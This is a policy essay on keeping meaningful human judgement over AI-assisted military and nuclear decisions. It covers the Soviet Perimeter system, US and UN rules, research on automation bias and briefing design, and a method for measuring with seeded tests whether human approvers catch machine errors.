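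Someone must still be alive to give the order. Britain addresses this through written pre-delegation. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who open them only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. A commander would have hours or longer to determine whether it had, because no missile would be about to destroy the submarine.

American presidents also gave senior commanders advance authority, beginning under Eisenhower in the 1950s. By October 1968, President Johnson's advisers were troubled by the existing plan, according to notes of a White House meeting published by the National Security Archive. If an attack killed the president or he could not be found, the plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. Johnson changed the instructions. Orders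 written in advance depend on their authors' guesses about a future crisis, so they need regular review.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built the most elaborate known system of this kind, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers call the Dead Hand. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it in favour of one with a crew in a deep bunker. His account draws largely on Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet missile forces.

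As Hoffman tells it, the sequence ran as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave the crew conditional authority.
2. Sensors for light, shock and radiation looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system checked whether the links to the leadership and the General Staff still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, the crew could launch special rockets. These would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the remaining nuclear forces.

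Yarynich thought Perimeter made war by mistake less likely. A leader with a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions, and so no launch. If it was true, the response would follow even if the leader died. On this argument, pre-delegation reduces the pressure to retaliate on an unconfirmed warning, which is the most dangerous decision in the chain.

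The three conditions provide a weaker safeguard than they appear to. A single accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion near Moscow could meet both the second and third by setting off the sensors and cutting the links to the leadership. The first gives no protection in a crisis, because the leadership would already have met it. The decision would then fall to a few officers in a bunker, with instructions that favour launching and no contact with anyone who might know the explosion was not an attack, and nobody can say whether they would hesitate as Petrov did.

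The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which added to the danger because a hidden system could not deter an American strike aimed at killing the Soviet leaders. It did guard against a hasty Soviet launch. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but little is known publicly about how it works today. Accounts of its design come from a handful of former insiders, and no public document establishes how much freedom the crew had.

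### Does human review lose the race?

In their essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that fast and stealthy missiles would leave American leaders too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system, possibly using AI, to carry out responses chosen in advance. Their argument rests on the general claim that a country whose people review each response will lose to one that lets machines act.

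The claim that responding faster gives an advantage is largely right in missile defence, where a crew may have only 30 seconds, because firing sooner can stop the incoming weapon. Nuclear retaliation doesn't stop incoming weapons. If a country's submarines and command posts would survive an attack, retaliating faster gains it little and removes its chance to notice a false alarm. If the command posts might not survive, the first remedy is to build ones that are more likely to.

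A second group hopes that AI can give people more time. Higgins, for example, argued that AI should help nuclear decision-makers without making their decisions. If AI cut the warning teams' assessment from three minutes to one in the time budget for a Russian attack, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. But there is no public case in which AI gave a leader more time to judge a nuclear warning.

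A third view is that commanders use any time they save to act sooner. The pace of American strikes on the first day of the war with Iran is consistent with this view, as is the pressure on intelligence analysts to share AI-assisted reports faster. RAND researchers led by Yuna Huh Wong ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because that was one game and planned air strikes differ from a nuclear alert.

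The last of the three views has the best evidence from actual operations, but it describes a habit that commanders can change. They could write the schedule into standing orders, so that faster software leads to an earlier briefing but not an earlier decision deadline. Without such an order, an officer who finishes the assessment in one minute will probably be asked for a recommendation within the next minute.

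### What American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a weapon to have performed adequately under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

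The directive does not require approval for every shot or define "appropriate". It usefully requires a weapon, by default, to stop or ask the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Other autonomous weapons need a special senior review, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. In effect, the Pentagon has already accepted the arrangement recommended above for interceptors.

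*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should first check for a newer version.

Advisers on the update disagree about how far it should go. CSIS wants the definitions to cover the software that links sensors to weapons, treating the whole chain as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions within the existing framework, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The Congressional Research Service notes that the present definitions rest mainly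 on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo neither selects nor engages a target, so the analyst who used it falls outside the directive. The CSIS proposal comes closer to covering the errors of 2026, but a definition broad enough to include every intelligence tool would be hard to enforce.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". A launch officer turning a key would satisfy this principle even if the president had relied entirely on a machine's summary of a false warning.

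### What governments have promised each other

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first such joint statement. It set up no inspections and did not mention the warnings that lead to the decision.

The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. In resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed, it demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. (The figure of 115 to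 8, with 44 abstentions, which Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* gives, is from the earlier vote in committee.)

General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and all the nuclear-weapon states opposed this one or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States, Britain and France had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so a vote against the resolution does not show that a government wants machines to launch missiles. The United States has objected to the forum as well as the content. On a separate resolution about military AI in general, which passed 167 to 5, the American delegation warned of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

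According to RSIS, Resolution 80/23 also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies affirming human control and put the subject on the 2026 agenda. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India said in the debate on 19 October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States said the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. No new vote on AI in nuclear command had been reported by late November, but 163 states in the committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an autonomous weapons instrument.

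Those negotiations depend on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Member states gave a group of governmental experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any of those three countries could therefore block the result.

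The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they largely don't cover strikes that an officer approves individually, even if the officer relies on a false summary and checks very little.

Two days earlier, on 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia had issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, and none of the clauses he quotes mentions AI. Hilotin (2026) reports in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI. This may reflect their talks more than the declaration's text, since Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times, *Trump,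 Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). No report describes a commitment on AI in nuclear command.

| Text | What it asks of the human | Force | Minimum time or evidence for the person deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Binds the Pentagon | None |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Positive action in carrying out a nuclear decision | Statement of policy | None |
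| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political | None |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Not binding | None |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | No reported clause on AI | Political | None |

The law of war comes closest to filling the last column. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) points out that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target. That duty concerns evidence, but what is feasible depends on the time available, so a commander who sets a very short deadline can make a proper check unfeasible.

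A national rule could close part of this gap without a treaty. It might bar anyone from authorising a strike on a building until an analyst has checked the target against imagery less than a month old, or require a president to hear separately from the satellite and radar teams. Governments would resist publishing exact times for nuclear decisions, because an opponent could plan around them. They could keep the times secret and still tell their legislature's oversight committees that the times have been set.

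### Who is responsible when approval is nominal

An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target takes responsibility for the decision without having time to check it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article of that name. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a system that others designed and the operator barely controlled.

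The aftermath of flight 752 fits the pattern. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces and gave the longest term to the commander of the missile unit. The unit did fail, but punishing those failures did not show how senior commanders had supervised it, or who had allowed airliners to keep leaving Tehran on a night when air defenders expected an attack.

Under the military-law doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent them. The doctrine is hard to apply when the error is an honest mistake, because there may be no crime for the superior to have prevented. There is also little official guidance. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, drafted five sets of procedures for units using AI in targeting because formal doctrine did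 not yet include them.

An armed force can assign responsibility by decision instead of by rank. The person who approves a strike is then responsible for the checks that the time and information allowed, while the commander who set the deadline and the number of staff is responsible for the checks those limits ruled out. If five officers on eight-hour shifts must clear 1,000 targets in a day, each target gets 2 minutes and 24 seconds of one officer's time. A commander who sets that quota has decided that nobody will spend 30 minutes comparing a target with recent imagery, and should sign for that decision before the first target reaches the list.

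## Preparing the information and the procedure for the person who signs

An officer who has 2 minutes and 24 seconds to consider a target can read about 570 words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. If those words are a fluent summary, the officer may see nothing that could expose a mistake. A good approval step starts with the evidence most likely to reveal an error and leaves time to ask about it.

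### What the briefing should contain

The ICRC wants people who use decision-support systems to be able to challenge an output and check it against another source. It thinks an attacker who relies on one output to decide whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to meet the duty to assess all the available information. The table applies that aim in seven entries, using an unidentified aircraft as the example.

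| What the approver receives | Example entry | Mistake it helps to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Original observations | Radar: 68 km away, 200 metres a second, climbing | A wrong label on correct data |
| Age of each observation | Position 4 seconds old; intelligence warning 9 days old | Treating old information as current |
| Provenance, including AI steps | Software classified the track; nobody has checked it | Taking a machine's inference for a colleague's finding |
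| Independence of the sources | Only one radar; the frigate has not reported | Counting one source twice |
| Best innocent explanation | Airliner with a faulty transponder | Reading every new fact as a sign of attack |
| Time left and the default | 3 minutes 45 seconds; hold fire if nobody answers | Rushing, or approving by silence |
| What would change the assessment | A descent, or a missile-guidance radar switching on | Keeping a first impression too long |

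The example entries come to fewer than 60 words, or about 15 seconds of reading.

Staff should attach a provenance label to each claim rather than to the whole document. If the report on the Chinese ship had only carried a note that AI had helped to write it, commanders would still not have known that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Each label should show whether software collected, interpreted or only worded the information, and name the last person who checked the claim against its source.

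The innocent explanation should predict something the crew can check. If the explanation is "airliner with a faulty transponder", the crew can check whether the aircraft is climbing, as an airliner should be just after takeoff. "Possible sensor error" gives them nothing to check in the time available.

### What the US Navy learned from a better display

After USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers watched experienced officers work through simulated air-defence missions with the displays then in use. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat even when new data contradicted it.

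*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display meant to reduce these errors. It drew each aircraft's past height and distance, so nobody had to remember them. It also listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it. In the refined version, an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, and each alert showed how long ago it was issued instead of the clock time. The designers left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

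Eight expert teams tested a prototype. Each team ran four scenarios, two with the prototype and two without, for a total of 32 runs.

| Measure | Effect of the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through | More |
| Critical contacts named late | No difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings, and radar illumination of threats | No difference |
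| Messages passing on basic sensor data | Fewer |

Earlier recognition is valuable because it leaves more time for checks. But the researchers could not test the parts of the display separately, so the results do not show whether the list of evidence for and against helped. Officers thought it would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of wrongful shots. The result for defensive action also depends on experts' scoring. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree on a version of the same index had been a major challenge.

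Training takes far more time than reading a new display. Giving a team all the TADMUS training would have taken about 12½ hours, so Johnston and colleagues planned a 5½-hour programme for the final experiment. It included a 2½-hour computer course that drew on the critical-thinking methods in Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*. They planned to compare eight teams that had both the training and the display with eight that had neither. Most of this time is spent before an alarm, when a crew has more of it to spare.

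### Judging before the machine's recommendation appears

With the briefing in front of them, the approver can follow four steps:

1. Look at the observations and record a view before the machine's recommendation appears.
2. Ask one independent source what it has observed.
3. Hear a colleague argue the opposite case.
4. Approve, refuse or take a reversible step.

Officers who form a judgement before seeing the program's answer can give a real second opinion. If they merely adopt the program's answer, the record shows two judgements, but the second adds no independent evidence.

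*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that a machine's advice anchors a person's later judgement, keeping it closer to the advice than it would otherwise be. The paper applies this idea from general psychology to military software but does not test it there. The best direct evidence comes from civilian tasks.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on choices about the nutrition of meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a buyer who relied on a user survey could remove the most effective safeguard.

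Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice can also lead people to reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. An officer who has committed to a view may therefore feel less need for confirmation, which is a reason to make requesting it compulsory.

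Making a judgement first does not stop people from abandoning it, as Holbrook's participants usually did when the robot disagreed. Recording that judgement at least makes a reversal visible. The procedure can then require the officer to name the new observation that justified the change, and the software's disagreement should not count as one.

### Asking for confirmation and hearing the opposite case

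The approver should ask the second source an open question, such as "What do you see on this bearing?" Asking "Can you confirm a fighter?" gives the other crew the expected answer before they look, so their reply may repeat the first assessment even though it comes from a different sensor.

The evidence for assigning someone to disagree is mixed. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed did more for the quantity and quality of a group's ideas than someone playing the part. The groups studied did not have to decide within minutes whether to fire, so the size of any benefit in a control room is unknown. A commander could ask each officer separately for a view, then give the role of dissenter to someone who already has doubts. If nobody has doubts, an assigned dissenter can still present the innocent explanation for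 the apparent threat.

At a normal speaking rate, 20 seconds allows about 50 words. The dissenter should use them to name one observation that doesn't fit and one check that could settle the matter. The approver should then answer aloud, because a raised hand or a nod does not show that the approver has understood the objection.

Officers also need to be able to refuse without harming their careers. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides a machine may take the blame if the override goes wrong, whereas someone who follows it can blame the machine. If a command also rewards officers for the number of targets they approve, a refusal button will hardly change their behaviour.

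### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested people on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their performance. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

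Explanations are more useful when they make an AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's route much less work than solving the maze. By that reasoning, "it fell from 3,000 to 1,500 metres in the last minute" is more useful than the vaguer "the flight pattern resembles an attack", because an officer can check the descent against the height plot in seconds.

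An AI's confidence scores may help people decide when to trust it without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing its confidence made them rely on it more selectively, but their accuracy did not improve. They often had no knowledge of their own to add when the AI was unsure. A low score is therefore most useful if it prompts the officer to check a source that the software has not used.

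None of these studies involved weapons, but they give a buyer little reason to accept an explanation panel or a percentage in place of the original observations.

### Which steps to drop as time shrinks

Amoroso and colleagues argue that in nuclear warning, verifying an AI's output could take as much time as the AI saves, or more. The argument is strongest when staff have to work out how a model reached its answer, and weaker when the check is a radar report that the warning teams would have requested anyway.

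The table gives a recommended order for dropping steps. The times show how long the person who signs has left, which is less than the time to impact.

| Step | Thirty minutes | Three minutes | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original observations | Read them and compare the summary with its sources | Look at the track for 15 seconds | Look at one item agreed beforehand, such as height |
| First view | Write it down with reasons | Choose "hostile", "harmless" or "cannot tell" | Drop |
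| Independent confirmation | Ask two sources and follow up | Ask one source one question | Use it only if it is already on the screen |
| Opposite case | Two minutes, with a reply | 20 seconds | Drop |
| AI's explanation | Read and check it | Drop | Drop |
| Decision | Approve, refuse or take a reversible step, then review it | Approve, refuse or take a reversible step | Allow or stop |

As time runs short, the procedure should drop the AI's explanation first, because it usually rearranges evidence the officer already has. It should drop the dissenter next, then the recorded first view. Independent confirmation can change the odds more than any discussion of the same data, so the procedure should keep it until a reply could no longer arrive in time. It should keep the original observations to the end. With thirty seconds left, the officer is mostly checking for one known exception to limits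 that a commander set earlier.

In the earlier nuclear time budget, the president had about seven minutes, so even the longest flight leaves time for roughly the three-minute version. Staff would have to request the second source's report before the briefing began.

### Does five seconds leave time to judge?

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to require a minimum human decision time of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* limits the rule to non-urgent decisions about people or platforms, such as ships, and exempts systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress.

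ARI bases its five-second minimum mainly on research into drivers who take back control from an automated car. It concludes that people need about three seconds for even minimal awareness, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, then more slowly after that. It says the armed services could raise the minimum, for instance where many civilians are present.

The main study behind those figures, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), gives weaker support than this suggests. Its 34 participants watched animated traffic for 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, but never for five, and then reproduced the positions and relative speeds of the surrounding cars. The largest gains in counting the cars came by 7 seconds and in placing them by 12, but judgements of speed were still improving at 20.

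Lu and colleagues warn that their results may underestimate the time drivers need, because the participants knew they would have to reproduce the scene and did not have to make any decisions. They also conclude that no single length of time fits all situations, because busier traffic takes longer to understand. Participants who felt they had had enough time were not noticeably more accurate, so whether an officer feels ready is a poor test of whether a review was long enough.

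Lu and colleagues summarise two simulator studies of how drivers respond to hazards with only a few seconds' notice. In one, few drivers handled a hazard safely with two seconds' notice, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. In the other, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016), drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along. Five seconds may be enough to react to an obvious danger, but a mislabelled airliner is more like the hidden pedestrian and may take longer to recognise.

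ARI also cites combat research in which position reports about ten seconds old made targets harder to identify, and takes this as a sign that waiting longer than ten seconds has real drawbacks. But those results concern stale data, and an officer can think for ten seconds while the display keeps updating.

The Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado in 2003 does not support the five-second minimum either. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds, while the British accident summary says the Patriot crew had about a minute. They could have had five seconds on either account. The computer had also classified the jet as an incoming missile, so the exemption for urgent defence might well have applied. ARI accepts that five seconds would not have solved the problem, but argues that it could make a solution possible.

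A person reading 240 words a minute can read 20 words in five seconds. Five seconds is enough time to recognise a symbol or notice that someone has selected the wrong track, but not to ask another crew what they see. If ten recommendations arrive together and their five-second periods run at the same time, one officer has an average of half a second for each. An Israeli officer described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target, which is four times as long as the rule requires.

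ARI wants human approval to become the normal arrangement, but a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires gives people only a veto. To require approval, the law would need to state that the weapon must not fire if nobody responds.

The proposal could still be useful because it would make commanders justify full automation, and Congress would learn from their notices how often they waived the rule. The strongest argument for a short minimum is that an opponent without one could act faster. That argument is weaker for decisions that are not urgent, because the commander has time for more than the minimum. For those decisions, Congress could require the approver to see the original observations and one independent source, however long that takes.

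The driving research offers only a rough guide to the minimum time a person needs to review an urgent decision usefully. If a person needs 7 to 12 seconds to understand an unfamiliar situation and another three to act on it, review takes about 10 to 15 seconds, even when all the evidence is already on the screen. With less time, a person can still stop something familiar and obviously wrong, but cannot weigh the evidence.

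### An aircraft with four minutes left

In this hypothetical example, an unidentified aircraft is 68 km from a warship and flying towards it at 200 metres a second. The captain must decide before the aircraft comes within 20 km, which leaves four minutes. One in 20 unidentified aircraft on this route is an attacker. The software uses speed, heading and the lack of a transponder reply, but not height, and it flags 90 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of harmless aircraft.

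The screen shows "hostile, 90 per cent". That figure was correct in exercises where half the aircraft were attackers. Attackers are much rarer on this route, so the same reading means a 32 per cent probability that the aircraft is hostile.

| Time left | With a bare recommendation | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | The captain reads "hostile, 90 per cent, engage" and has a missile made ready | The screen shows only the track and the deadline. The captain sees a climbing aircraft and records "cannot tell" |
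| 3:45 | The crew sends a radio warning | The recommendation appears with its provenance. The captain asks a nearby frigate what its camera shows |
| 3:00 | Nobody answers the warning, and the captain takes this as another sign of attack | An officer argues that it is an airliner with a faulty transponder. The crew sends a warning and turns the ship to a better defensive position |
| 2:00 | The captain asks whether the aircraft is still hostile, and the operator reads out the same score | The frigate reports an airliner |
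| 1:00 | The captain approves, and the ship fires | The captain refuses to fire but keeps tracking, in case the aircraft dives or switches on a guidance radar |
| 0:00 | The missile has hit an airliner | The aircraft continues to climb |

Suppose 20 per cent of attackers and 80 per cent of harmless aircraft climb on this route. Seeing the climb lowers the probability of an attack from 32 to 11 per cent. Suppose also that the frigate's crew would report "airliner" for 5 per cent of attackers and 90 per cent of harmless aircraft. A report of "airliner" then lowers the probability to under 1 per cent. If the aircraft had been descending and the frigate's crew had reported that it was not an airliner, the probability would have been 95 per cent, and the captain would have had two minutes left to fire.

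The procedure takes about a minute of the captain's attention. How well it works depends largely on the frigate, as the next table shows. The table covers 4,000 unidentified aircraft, 200 of them attackers. The software flags 180 of the attackers and 380 of the harmless aircraft. The captain fires whenever the probability of an attack is above 50 per cent, the illustrative threshold used earlier, and all errors are independent.

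| How the captain decides on flagged aircraft | Flagged attackers not fired on | Harmless aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 380 |
| Uses the procedure, and the frigate answers in time | 9 | 38 |
| Uses the procedure, but the frigate does not answer | 36 | 76 |

When the frigate answers, the captain avoids 342 wrongful shots but lets nine more attackers through. Without an answer, the captain can judge only by height and wrongly spares every attacker that climbs. A real captain would not calculate these odds during an alarm, so staff would have to work out beforehand which combinations of reports justify firing.

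In all three cases, the software also fails to flag 20 attackers. The captain receives no recommendation about those aircraft, so this procedure starts only if someone else in the crew is watching the unflagged tracks.

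## Testing whether human approval catches errors

The error rates in the frigate example are invented. A navy can measure real ones with a *seeded test*, in which it hides known errors and false alarms among ordinary cases and counts how many the approvers stop. If officers approve every recommendation, their command cannot tell whether the software is rarely wrong or the officers have stopped checking it without running such a test.

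### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | Wrong ones refused, divided by all wrong ones | Little higher than the share of correct ones refused |
| Correct recommendations refused | Correct ones refused, divided by all correct ones | Real threats get through |
| Time per decision | From the evidence appearing to the decision | Too short to read the evidence |
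| Performance without the machine | Threats found when the software is silent or switched off | Far below performance with the software working |

An answer that arrives after the deadline should count as the default action. A late approval is therefore a refusal if the default is to hold fire, and a late refusal is an approval if the default is to fire.

Decision times can show that an approval came too quickly for anyone to have read the evidence, but they cannot confirm that anyone read it. Speed and confidence can also improve without any gain in accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of AI agents. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

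Testers should measure separately how crews perform when the software is on but reports nothing and how they perform when it is switched off. Crews know they have to search when it is off, but they may find the lack of a report reassuring when it is on.

### What the approval rate can reveal

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewers reject 20. Even if every rejection is right, the reviewers still approve 30 wrong recommendations, so they catch at most 40 per cent of the 50 errors. A commander can calculate this upper limit from existing records, provided someone has measured the software's error rate.

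| Reviewer | Total refused | Wrong ones stopped, of 50 | Correct ones refused, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the obvious errors | 20 | 20 (40%) | 0 |
| Refuses 1 in 20 at random | 50 | 2 or 3 (5%) | 47 or 48 (5%) |
| Checks the evidence | 90 | 45 (90%) | 45 (5%) |
| Refuses everything | 1,000 | 50 (100%) | 950 (100%) |

The approval rate can be evidence that human review is weak, but not that it is strong. A reviewer who rejects recommendations at random, but rejects as many as there are errors, has the same approval rate as one who catches every error. If errors are rare, the random reviewer stops almost none of them.

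*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This is too strict for short runs. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, there is a 90 per cent chance that a run of 100 contains no errors, so an officer could properly approve them all. Over 3,000 recommendations, that chance falls to 5 per cent, and approving every one looks suspicious.

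### Running a seeded test

The steps below suit a crew that approves missile shots at unidentified aircraft. A team that checks target lists could use the same steps with different errors.

1. Set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The crew might have to stop 90 per cent of wrong recommendations while refusing no more than 5 per cent of correct ones.
2. Choose realistic errors, such as a direction finder 105 degrees out, a climbing aircraft reported as descending, or one radar track counted twice. The crew must be able to find the evidence that exposes each error before the deadline, or the test measures luck.
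3. Ask people who did not build the test to pick out the planted cases by appearance alone. If they do better than chance, rebuild the cases.
4. Hide the errors among normal cases at irregular intervals.
5. Keep the usual staffing, radio traffic and time limits. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing nuclear AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.
6. Include true threats, some with a correct recommendation to fire and some that the software misses. A crew that refuses everything then fails.
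7. Record what each person's screen displayed, what they opened, whom they asked and when they decided.
8. Remove every planted item afterwards, and check each system that could have copied it.

A wrong recommendation planted in a live weapon system could kill someone, so the test should run on a simulator or on replayed data, with the launchers disconnected. The NORAD alarm of November 1979 began when test data reached a live display. On a smaller scale, a test image mistaken for a real threat closed the security checkpoints at Atlanta's airport in April 2006. Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006) explains that the X-ray software inserted test images and normally flashed "This is a test" after a short delay. That day no message appeared, so screeners searched the bags by hand for a suspicious device that did not exist, and the alarm continued after they found nothing.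 The checkpoints stayed shut for about two hours, and Associated Press' *Security scare disrupts planes* (2006) reported at least 120 affected flights.

At Atlanta, the software that planted the image was also supposed to identify it as a test. A controller outside the crew should therefore hold a separate list of planted items and be able to cancel an alarm by telephone. If the controller is slow to answer, the crew should never take the delay as a sign that the alarm is a test.

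Exercises also lack the fear and consequences of real combat. An officer who suspects a test may look harder than usual, or may approve a shot more readily because nobody will die. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says such tests plausibly overstate how many errors people catch in real work. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing one, since a crew that misses errors in a calm simulator is unlikely to catch more of them under attack.

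Some decisions are hard to test with planted errors. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) point out that nobody can prove AI advice on starting a war wrong, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Testers can still plant a factual error, such as a reported troop movement that a photograph contradicts, but they cannot score whether going to war was wise.

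### How many trials are enough

Let *p* be the true share of wrong recommendations that get past the crew. If the trials are independent, the chance that none gets past in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest value of *p* that a clean result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

highest p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a crew catches the error in every one of 30 trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. When a crew misses no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of this limit.

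| Planted errors | Highest true failure rate if none passes | If one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Measuring how often a crew wrongly refuses to authorise a response to a real threat requires a separate sample, as large as the sample of planted errors. The planted errors also have to differ from one another. Repeating ten errors thirty times gives 300 trials, but these mainly test whether the crew remembers the ten errors.

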